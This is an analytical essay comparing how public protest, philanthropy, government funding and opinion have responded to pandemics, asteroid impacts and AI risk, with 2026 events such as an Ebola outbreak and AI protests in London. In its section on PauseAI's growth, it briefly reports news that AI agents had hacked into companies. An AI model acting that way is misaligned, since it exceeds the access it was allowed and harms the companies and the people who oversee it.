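Nita Madhav and colleagues, in a 2023 paper for the Center for Global Development, used simulations of disease spread to estimate a 2.5% to 3.3% chance each year of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19, or about 50% over 25 years. Multiplying 2.5% by some 20 million deaths gives half a million expected deaths a year, which is a minimum because a few of those pandemics would be far worse. That is thousands of times the 91 expected deaths a year from asteroids. The chance of a pandemic causing a global catastrophe is much lower, at 1.8% by 2100 on the superforecasters' figures.

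Much of the concern about future epidemics is that people will cause one, by accident or on purpose. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study in which 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated how AI would change that risk. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models matched expert teams on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Most participants expected no model to do so until after 2030, but one already had by the time the study came out.

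An annual risk of 0.3% amounts to about a 7% chance over 25 years, and 1.5% to about 31%. The specialists thought that safeguards on AI models, along with checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA, could bring the annual risk back down to about 0.4%. If they are right, these measures would reverse most of a fivefold increase in risk, but few people outside the field have heard of the increase or the measures.

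Madhav's simulations rest on firmer evidence than these opinions, since natural epidemics have happened many times, though the deadliest of them are still rare.

### The agreement and the outbreak of 2026

Diplomats did more to prepare for the next pandemic than any public movement did. On May 20, 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Most public mobilization around the agreement opposed it. More than 150,000 people signed a British petition demanding a referendum before the government joined any such treaty, and supporters had no campaign of similar size.

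Countries still can't sign the Pandemic Agreement until they settle an annex under which those that share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens would get fair access to the resulting vaccines and drugs. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and are now aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

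In September, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and what laboratories must do when they find one. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, published by the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reports that one of the Pandemic Agreement's architects warned of the harm delay could do. Poorer countries may well be right to hold out, since they waited longest for COVID-19 vaccines and will have less leverage once they have signed. But few voters in any country will punish their government for taking another year.

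World leaders also renewed their commitment to preparedness at the United Nations in September, according to WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026). A July draft of their declaration, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), expressed concern that the world was "still insufficiently prepared".

Funding is consistent with that judgment. The Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks, started in November 2022 with $1.4 billion in pledges. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. For 2026, the US Congress gave $615.6 million to global health security, the budget line that supports the Pandemic Fund and similar bodies. Health Policy Watch reports that this was about 12% less than the year before.

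Then Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By late June, five weeks after officials declared the outbreak, there were 1,138 confirmed cases there and in Uganda, and the African Union's health agency appealed for $1.4 billion (Xinhua, *Africa CDC seeks 1.4 bln USD as Ebola cases surpass 1,130*, 2026). The day before the appeal, the White House was preparing to ask Congress for a similar sum (Hunnicutt, *Trump to seek more than $1.4 billion in Ebola funding from Congress*, 2026). Part of it would pay for a quarantine center in Kenya for exposed Americans, and another $500 million was meant to keep the virus from reaching the United States. The request was more than twice the year's budget for global health security.

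The United States reacted quickly once an outbreak began. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) finds that American funding arrived as fast as in past outbreaks, or faster. It also notes that since 2025 the government had abolished its foreign aid agency, USAID, and reorganized the rest of its response system, with unknown consequences.

The international response was still running short in August, when 2,516 people had died and the UN's Ebola coordinator said "we're only covered for the next weeks" (allAfrica, *DR Congo Ebola Outbreak Spreading Exponentially, UN Responders Warn*, 2026). By December 2, DR Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026).

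More money earlier might not have stopped the outbreak, because it is in a war zone, where fighting and displacement make it hard to reach patients. But some of the failures were in basic work that depends on people trained beforehand. In June, health workers were listing an average of eight contacts per patient, when they should have found at least 20. The head of the African agency blamed insecurity, a shortage of funds and a health workforce without enough training.

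## Asteroids: public money without a public movement

Natural causes, including asteroid impacts, had the lowest estimates in the 2022 tournament, and no asteroid has ever drawn a mass protest. The lack of protest fits the low estimates, but governments have a more orderly response to asteroids than to pandemics, which kill far more people on average. Government-funded astronomers search for dangerous asteroids every night, NASA has changed the orbit of one by crashing a spacecraft into it, and the United Nations has a working procedure for warning governments of a possible impact.

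### From the dinosaurs to a deflection test

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and two chemists reported unusually large amounts of iridium in a thin layer of clay that formed when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometers wide had hit the Earth and raised enough dust to stop photosynthesis. Geologists argued about the proposal for a decade, until they identified a crater of the right age and size in Mexico.

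The hypothesis gave astronomers a reason to ask for telescopes. At Congress's request, NASA convened a group of specialists. In 1992 they proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a network of six telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Congress did not fund it.

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. The odds of an impact on Earth had not changed, but people could now see that such collisions still happen. That month a House committee asked NASA for a plan to find the large asteroids near Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of those wider than a kilometer within ten years, and it reached that goal a few years late.

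The films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* also came out in 1998. Universe Today's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Was Earth's First Real-Life Defense Test* suggests that people who grew up watching them now hold senior jobs at space agencies. The films may have helped with recruitment, but they can't have started the search, which astronomers had proposed six years earlier.

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020, but provided little money. NASA fell far short of that target. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* cites estimates that astronomers had found between 38% and 55% of these objects by about 2023.

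In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 meters wide exploded without warning over Chelyabinsk, Russia. It damaged over 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people, according to a review for NASA, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025). Later that year the UN General Assembly endorsed two new bodies, neither based on a treaty. The International Asteroid Warning Network connects observatories, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to plan a deflection. Universe Today links the warning network to Chelyabinsk, but a UN working group had been preparing the proposal for years, so the explosion probably just made it easier to approve.

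In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 meters wide that orbits a larger one. The collision changed its speed by 2.6 millimeters per second and its orbital period by 33 minutes. A push that small would move an asteroid only about 800 kilometers in ten years, though its motion around the Sun could enlarge the shift. Deflection therefore depends on finding the asteroid many years before it would hit Earth.

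### What NASA spends

NASA's inspector general reported that the agency's spending on near-Earth objects rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. Part of that increase came from a budget request, made two months after the Chelyabinsk explosion, that doubled the previous figure of $20 million. The explosion may not have been the only reason for the increase, because NASA also wanted to find an asteroid for astronauts to visit. By 2019, when NASA was building DART, the planetary defense budget was about $150 million. For 2024 the White House requested around $250 million, mostly for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will look for asteroids.

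NEO Surveyor will do much the same job as Sentinel, the telescope the B612 Foundation could not raise enough private money for. NASA was still assembling NEO Surveyor in October (NASA, 2026), and Borzych gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date.

Planetary defense is part of NASA's science budget. For 2026 the White House proposed cutting that budget by 47%, but Congress cut it by only 1%, to $7.25 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027 the White House again proposed cutting it by nearly half (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). The effect on planetary defense is hard to judge because the request leaves out what NASA actually spent in the last completed year, which prevents a line-by-line comparison (The Planetary Society, *Missing funding data*). In November a Senate subcommittee recommended $24.9 billion for NASA as a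 whole (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). That is slightly more than the roughly $24.4 billion implied for 2026 by the size of the White House's proposed cut.

The public did take part in these budget fights. The Planetary Society, a membership organization with defending Earth among its three main aims, says tens of thousands of advocates joined its campaign to save NASA science. A photograph in Space.com's *Deja vu* shows people holding signs against the cuts in July 2025. These advocates were defending space science in general, and planetary defense benefited from support that came largely from interest in Mars rovers and space telescopes.

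### How searching lowers the estimate

Analysts estimate yearly deaths from asteroid impacts by multiplying the number of asteroids, the chance that a given asteroid hits the Earth in a year, and the number of people an impact would kill.

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* simulated five million asteroids over 150 years, or 750 million asteroid-years, and three hit the Earth. That is four impacts per billion asteroid-years, the same rate that *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) reports. There are probably about 22,800 asteroids at least 140 meters wide, so at that rate one should hit the Earth roughly every 11,000 years. But three hits is a small sample, and two other recent studies suggest an interval of about 25,000 years.

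Deaths are much harder to estimate for asteroids of this size, because nearly everything depends on where one lands. An asteroid wider than a kilometer is simpler in that respect, since it could cause crop failures around the world wherever it hit. There are about a thousand of these. A 2002 study of large asteroids found a rate of 1.68 impacts per billion asteroid-years. If each impact killed a billion people, the calculation would be:

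1,000 asteroids × 1.68 impacts per billion asteroid-years × 1 billion deaths = 1,680 deaths per year

Astronomers have now found about 95% of these asteroids, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The undiscovered 5% account for the remaining 84 expected deaths a year. The figure of a billion deaths is an assumption. The newer rate of four per billion would give 4,000 expected deaths a year before the search and 200 after it. At either rate, the search removes 95% of the estimated risk.

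If the search had found an asteroid heading for Earth, the estimated risk would have risen instead. The search did not change the actual rate of impacts, and estimates of that rate for asteroids at least 140 meters wide have stayed broadly similar since 1958. Much of the estimated danger from large asteroids came from uncertainty that telescopes could remove for a few million dollars a year. The estimated risk of nuclear war cannot be lowered in the same way, because nobody can catalog future wars and rule out 95% of them.

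Spending on planetary defense has therefore risen as the estimated risk has fallen. Most of the increase in NASA's budget came after expected deaths had dropped to 91 a year. That can still be reasonable, because the remaining asteroids cost more to find and a warning is more useful to people who can deflect the asteroid. If a program costing $150 million a year eliminated all 91 expected deaths, it would cost about $1.6 million per death prevented. That is below the $10 million or more that US agencies typically consider preventing a death to be worth, but well above the cost of preventing one with antibiotics.

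### Two months of 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how public attention responds when the estimated danger changes within weeks. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered it on December 27, 2024. It was about 60 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city, and soon after the discovery the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth on December 22, 2032, was about 0.05%.

That chance passed 1% in late January and reached 3.1% on February 18, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). New observations halved it the next day. It fell to 0.28% on February 20, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero*, and to 0.004% by February 24.

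The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) says that it is normal for the estimated chance of impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometers long. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometers wide, so it covers 1% of the line, and the chance of impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 430,000 kilometers and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. Another observation can then show that the asteroid will cross a part of the line away from the Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

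Astronomers use the Torino scale to rate how much attention an asteroid deserves, from 0 to 10, based on its size and probability of impact. Nearly all asteroids stay at 0, which is meant to signal a very low priority for scientists and the public, according to *2024 YR4* (2026). The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, at which the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. Only Apophis, a much larger asteroid that briefly had a 2.7% chance of impact in 2004, had ever been rated higher.

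News coverage did rise with the odds, as The Independent noted. Borzych counted more than 75 news reports in the four weeks after January 29, and NASA's posts about the asteroid on X each got hundreds of thousands of views. *Temporary scars, February stars* (Igordebraga, CAWylie and colleagues, 2025) lists the most popular articles on English Wikipedia. The one on 2024 YR4 was the fourth most edited between January 24 and February 24, with 1,260 revisions, but it wasn't among the ten most viewed in any week from February 2 to 22. In the week the odds peaked, fewer people read it than read about the third season of *The White Lotus*. Wikipedia views may understate interest, since some people may have gone straight to the news, but the contrast between edits and views suggests that a small group of enthusiasts cared far more than everyone else.

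Planetary defense officials mostly tried to calm people down. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact also meant a 99% chance of a miss. NASA asked other organizations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might hit. An amateur published one anyway, and a newspaper redrew it to include several countries not on the original.

The response to asteroid 2024 YR4 didn't depend on public alarm, because governments had already agreed on the thresholds for acting. The warning network must notify the UN when an object more than ten meters wide has over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, and on January 29, 2025, it did so for the first time outside an exercise. The attention that mattered most came from other astronomers, who gave up time on some of the world's largest telescopes. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4 during a Torino scale level 3 alert*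 (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) credits observations from these telescopes in late February with ruling out the impact.

Missing equipment also contributed to the scare. The radar telescope at Arecibo, Puerto Rico, collapsed in 2020. One radar astronomer told Borzych that it would have had a reasonable chance of keeping the asteroid's rating below level 3. With better equipment, the public might hardly have heard of 2024 YR4.

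### Why specialists were enough

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids that might hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA, more than for any other task on the list. Only 12% said the same of sending astronauts to the Moon. In Pew's 2018 survey, monitoring asteroids ranked a close second to monitoring the climate.

Survey respondents compared NASA's tasks with each other, not with hospitals or schools, so their ranking doesn't show that they are very worried about asteroids. NASA's budget doesn't follow the ranking either, since the Moon program gets many times more money. Public approval probably made it easier for Congress to fund the asteroid search, but there is little sign that voters demanded it.

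Low cost is a better explanation. Even $150 million is well under 1% of NASA's budget, and the first surveys cost far less, so a few persuasive scientists and interested members of Congress could get the money without anyone having to give up much. Planetary defense also doesn't threaten any industry's profits. Cutting emissions threatens oil companies, and strict limits on AI would reduce its developers' revenue, but planetary defense has only had to compete with other space missions.

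Congress could also give one agency a numerical target and a deadline, then check the result. Astronomers knew of a few hundred near-Earth asteroids in the mid-1990s, more than 14,000 by 2016 and 40,000 by November 2025, according to ESA. Pandemic preparedness has no single responsible agency and no measure as simple as a count of asteroids.

The specialists did best when their requests were cheap. NASA nearly met its 1998 deadline but missed the more expensive 2020 target by a wide margin, and no politician seems to have lost votes over it. In 2022, NASA delayed the launch of NEO Surveyor by about two years to save money for other missions. Staffing is also thin. When wildfires forced most of NASA's orbit analysts in California to evacuate in January 2025, one of them continued the calculations for 2024 YR4 from Idaho.

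## Artificial intelligence: protest, funding and opinion up to December 2026

AI had the highest extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament, but the largest march over its dangers so far drew at most about 1,000 people. Local opposition to data centers, which house the computers AI runs on, is far larger. It blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Mobilization over AI therefore looks tiny or substantial depending on whether those local campaigns are counted.

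### From open letters to marches

The first large mobilizations over advanced AI were open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major lab stopped. That May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. It didn't commit them to any specific action, which probably made it easier to sign.

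The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, was more demanding. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and by early 2026 well over 100,000 people had signed.

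Street protest began on a much smaller scale. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), PauseAI's UK director, Joseph Miller, says that he and the organizer were the only people at the group's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. That October, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023) advertised protests in seven places in six countries, to be followed by one on November 1 at Bletchley Park, where governments were holding a summit on AI safety.

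A PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 still drew only a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. On February 28, 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, and Pull the Plug, one of the organizing groups, counted 500 over the whole day. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI. That is true only on a narrow definition that excludes the 2023 strike by about 11,500 American film and television writers, which lasted nearly five months. Their demands included limits on AI, though pay mattered at least as much.

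PauseAI's support grew suddenly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit his job and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. Newspapers were also reporting that AI agents had hacked into companies. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's UK campaign within days. On September 15, campaigners protested at the gates of Downing Street, the British prime minister's office. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) links that protest to an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. By then more than 70 British parliamentarians were pressing for international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

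Four more protests had taken place by early December. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covers an October walkout across the United States, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* (2026) covers a demonstration in San Francisco on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The other two were in London. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported on the first in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, as did Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Royle (2026) describes the second in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*.

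| Date in 2026 | Protest | Reported turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | March past AI companies' offices, London | About 300 at its peak | Company heads should publicly support a pause |
| October 20 | Walkout in 50 US cities and on campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's office in San Francisco | A freeze on AI development, and new federal laws |
| November | Demonstration outside Anthropic, San Francisco | More than 100 | A ban on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) |
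| November 21 | PauseAI march, London | "Hundreds" (Anadolu Ajansı) or about 1,000 (Mills) | Stricter regulation and a moratorium on advanced AI |
| December 5 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | Democratic control of AI and limits on data centers |

The two figures for November 21 may not conflict, since a crowd of 900 would fit both. But Mills writes for a small AI news site and may be repeating the organizers' figure, so "hundreds" is the safer description. PauseAI's London crowds more than tripled in nine months if about 1,000 people came, but hardly grew if 400 did, despite the tens of thousands of new sign-ups. Even the higher figure means at most about one marcher for every 20 people who had signed up, though many of those people probably live far from London.

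The October walkout is harder to measure. If every city had drawn about two dozen people, as the protest at OpenAI's office did, about 1,200 would have taken part. Rallies on large campuses may have been much bigger. The walkout was also on a Tuesday, when it is harder for people with jobs to attend.

Even by generous estimates, these protests are thousands of times smaller than the climate strikes of September 2019. They have also grown more slowly. Greta Thunberg's school strike went from one person to more than a million in seven months, while PauseAI UK took three years to go from two people to about a thousand.

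Some campaigning takes place outside street protests. PauseAI UK describes a weekend conference where European politicians discussed the EU's AI law with volunteers, several of whom later met their own members of the European Parliament.

### Different fears at the same marches

PauseAI and the American group Stop the AI Race mainly worry about loss of control, the possibility that humans will be unable to stop or correct very capable AI systems. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer, suspended her astrophysics studies because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years, as she explains in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*.

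Pull the Plug concentrates on harms that people can already see. Frieda Lurken, who had helped start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, founded it in late 2025 to campaign for legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists copyright theft, misinformation, surveillance, data centers and pressure on public services among its reasons for the December march, but doesn't mention extinction. People signing up could join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc.

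Irreplaceable, which organized the October walkout, is broader still. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national labor unions launched it in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and push for federal laws. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners. Judging by their names and known work, only about three exist mainly to campaign on AI. The others include the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, Women's March and Food & Water Watch.

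The groups overlap. PauseAI and Pull the Plug organized the February march together, and its speakers covered extinction, corporate power and damage from existing AI products. Many of the marchers who talked to Transformer were worried about data centers and water. A picture-book illustrator had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything." Outside OpenAI's office in October, protesters held signs about water and about Big Tech's power, and one of the speakers came from Stop the AI Race.

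An activist who interrupted a panel on AI in London that September made both kinds of argument. She shouted that people were scared of a 10% chance of AI destroying everyone within ten years, and of data centers pushing two-thirds of the country into drought, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*.

Working together gives the extinction campaigners access to the experienced organizers and large memberships they lack, but it makes the crowds harder to interpret. Someone who marches to protect illustrators' copyright has not mobilized against a global catastrophe, and leaving such people out would make an already small movement smaller. Leaving them out may be too strict, though, because climate marches also attract people with other causes, and a freeze on AI development would affect the extinction risk whatever its supporters'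 reasons were. The differing demands are a larger difficulty, because a law to pay artists for training data could satisfy many of the marchers without changing the risk of losing control of AI.

Jobs could become the strongest shared concern. Huck cites a survey in which 35% of graduates thought AI was threatening their career prospects, and a student at the December march spoke about graduating into widespread unemployment. For now, more people act on data centers than on any other AI issue.

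### Opposition to data centers

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks local disputes over data centers in the United States. According to its *Q1 2026* (2026), opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first. Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled in three months, to 833.

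The second quarter was quieter. Opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, and the number of groups rose only to 843, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Opposition may not have weakened, since the 45 projects were more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in those months. Counts of contested projects also leave out any that developers never propose because of local restrictions. By September, state and local governments were often acting before a specific project existed, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). New York's governor had launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, and Cleveland's council had approved a temporary pause.

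Extinction campaigners have had no comparable success, and AI companies have kept releasing more powerful models. A petition against a data center in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in a single quarter, several times what the Statement on Superintelligence collected in its first few months. In Britain, a campaigner from Great Torrington, a small town in Devon, told Royle that hundreds of people had joined public meetings about a data center planned nearby. Turnout was similar at the national march in London, which 35 of the Devon campaigners attended.

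The dollar figures call for some caution because they count the full value of each project. A $10 billion data center that opponents delay by six months would add as much to the total as one they stop for good. Data Center Watch also sells its detailed reports as a guide to political risk, which gives it some reason to make the opposition look strong. But the moratoriums are public record, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* suggests that most Americans agree with the opponents.

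Little of this is about catastrophe. Residents mostly object to the water and electricity that data centers use and the land they take up. Cheryl, a farmer and councillor in Devon, fears that the center would need billions of liters of water in a year of drought. Residents can also take these objections to a council or planning authority that can reject a data center, while people worried about extinction have no such local hearing.

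Opposition to data centers might still reduce the danger from AI, although most people signing the petitions are not trying to do that. Training advanced AI takes enormous amounts of computing power, so fewer data centers could slow progress and leave more time for safety research. TechSpot describes local opposition as a real constraint on the industry's expansion. However, developers can often build in another state or country, and a company short of computing power might cut its safety experiments before it cuts the training of its next model. The opposition could therefore have little effect on risk, or even increase it.

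### Donations and political spending

Donors spend far more on studying AI safety than on organizing the public. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. Donors probably gave between $100 million and $300 million in total for AI safety in 2025, excluding AI companies' own safety research and government institutes. The range is wide because funders define the field differently and some publish their grants late or not at all.

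Even the top of that range is a twentieth of the $6 billion that foundations gave for climate mitigation in 2024. Most of the money pays for technical research, policy analysis and training for people entering the field, just as most nuclear philanthropy pays for experts. PauseAI UK, by contrast, runs on about £100,000 a year, and in early 2026 it had no confirmed funding beyond June.

Much larger sums may be coming from the AI industry. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to medical research and "AI resilience", without saying how much would go to each or by when. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the November share sale valued their company at about $1.7 trillion. A small part of that would exceed everything donors have ever spent on AI safety. But donors whose wealth comes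 from an AI company may prefer to fund research rather than protests against that company.

The industry also spends heavily on politics. Leading the Future, an American super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), reported raising $125 million in 2025, nearly a thousand times PauseAI UK's annual budget. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposes candidates who favor what it sees as excessive state regulation of AI. By early 2026 Meta had put about $65 million into its own political committees.

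In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million lobbying the US federal government. Meta spent about $26 million, but that also covered subjects other than AI, such as privacy and children's safety online.

AI companies finance the main opposition to AI regulation in elections, but also a good part of the support for it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That gift was probably larger than the combined annual budgets of all the groups that organize protests over extinction risk from AI.

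Philanthropic spending on AI safety and the industry's political spending were therefore roughly equal in 2025, but a dollar given for safety research has much less direct influence on Congress than a dollar given to a super PAC. This is because super PACs spend their money on winning elections, while American charities can't support candidates and can do only limited lobbying.

### What the public thinks

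Most polls on AI risk ask about it directly, which can suggest the idea to respondents. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, avoids this with an open question. It asks American adults to list three events, from most to least probable, that they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk, but not someone who says only "technology", which it considers too vague.

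The share who mentioned AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, in 2026. Each figure comes from about 300 people. For the whole period, the margin of error on the change is:

1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 300 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 300) ≈ 5.6 percentage points

The 17-point rise is three times the margin of error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The increase from 12% to 15% is within the margin and could be noise.

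The Observatory calls its method rough. Some participants gave careless or contradictory answers, and the Observatory doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. It recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they may follow technology more closely than most Americans do. That would make the 24% misleading but would affect the trend less, unless the kind of people using the site changed.

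Readers of the results also pointed out that someone may know about the risk from AI but leave it out because they think three other dangers are likelier. The Observatory accepts this but doubts that it affects the results much, since few people have three other extinction risks in mind. One reader thought that if a quarter of the public lists AI unprompted, the awareness campaign has nearly succeeded. The Observatory is less satisfied because it thinks majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction is still unlikely, even though many respondents back a government-imposed pause when asked.

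These answers also indirectly reflect how much people have heard about the danger in the news. The share rose five points in the four months after December 2022, a period when ChatGPT was new and the Future of Life Institute published its letter, but only three points over the following year. Miller dates the real change in coverage to September 2026. He told Foot that, after three years of campaigning, the subject was suddenly "all over the news".

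Concern is much higher, and shows less sign of rising, when pollsters ask about AI directly. In YouGov polls, about 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023 that AI would cause the end of the human race, and about 43% were in June 2025. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. More people may now think of AI when they think about extinction, while the share who worry when a pollster raises the subject has hardly changed.

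Polls commissioned by campaigners find strong support for restrictions. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. In an American poll that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported the current pace of development with little regulation. People can easily agree that a dangerous-sounding technology should be proven safe first, and neither question mentioned possible drawbacks of a ban, such as slower medical research or an advantage for China. But the margins are wide enough that more people would probably still favor restrictions than oppose them if the wording were milder.

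AI ranks much lower when people name their own priorities. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. Through 2025, about 1% or fewer named AI or advancing technology, far fewer than named the economy, immigration or the government. The warnings of September 2026 may have raised that figure, but it would have to be many times higher before members of Congress had to fear losing their seats over AI.

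## How closely mobilization follows magnitude, across the five hazards and in larger samples

On some measures, the hazards that experts rate most dangerous also attract the most effort, but on others effort does not match the ratings. Five hazards are too few to settle the question. Studies of diseases, news coverage and disasters cover many more cases, and their results range from no relation between effort and deaths to a moderate one.

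### The five hazards in one table

Most of the probabilities below are superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament. The tournament left out climate change, so that row uses Ord's and Halstead's guesses for existential catastrophe, a broader outcome than extinction. The last column comes from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August 2025 poll in which 1,128 Americans chose up to three likely causes of human extinction.

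| Hazard | Global catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Largest protest in a day | Philanthropy per year | News coverage | Americans who picked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Not asked | 0.1% (Ord) or 0.001% (Halstead) | 4.4 million, 2019 | $6 billion | Peaked in 2021 | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | Nearly 1 million, 1982 | $47 million | Fell after 1983 | 55% |
| Pandemics | 1.8% | 0.012% | Small groups of bereaved relatives | At least $60 million | Surges during outbreaks | 26% |
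| Asteroids and other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | None | Probably a few million dollars | Brief peak in early 2025 | 22% (asteroids only) |
| AI | 2.13% (AI experts: 12%) | 0.38% (AI experts: 3%) | About 1,000 at most, 2026 | $100 million to $300 million | Rose sharply in September 2026 | 16% |

Several entries are rough. The pandemic row leaves out the crowds that marched against restrictions, since they weren't asking for more prevention. Its funding figure covers only the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, so the true total must be higher. In 2022, each pledged $150 million over five years to CEPI, a coalition that develops vaccines against epidemic diseases. Nobody seems to have counted news stories about all five hazards in the same way, so the news column can't be used to rank them.

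Protest size varies far more across hazards than the risk estimates do. The largest rally against nuclear weapons, in 1982, was about a thousand times the size of the largest march over AI, although superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe only about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. But the antinuclear protests of 2026 were small, and AI probably drew larger protests that year.

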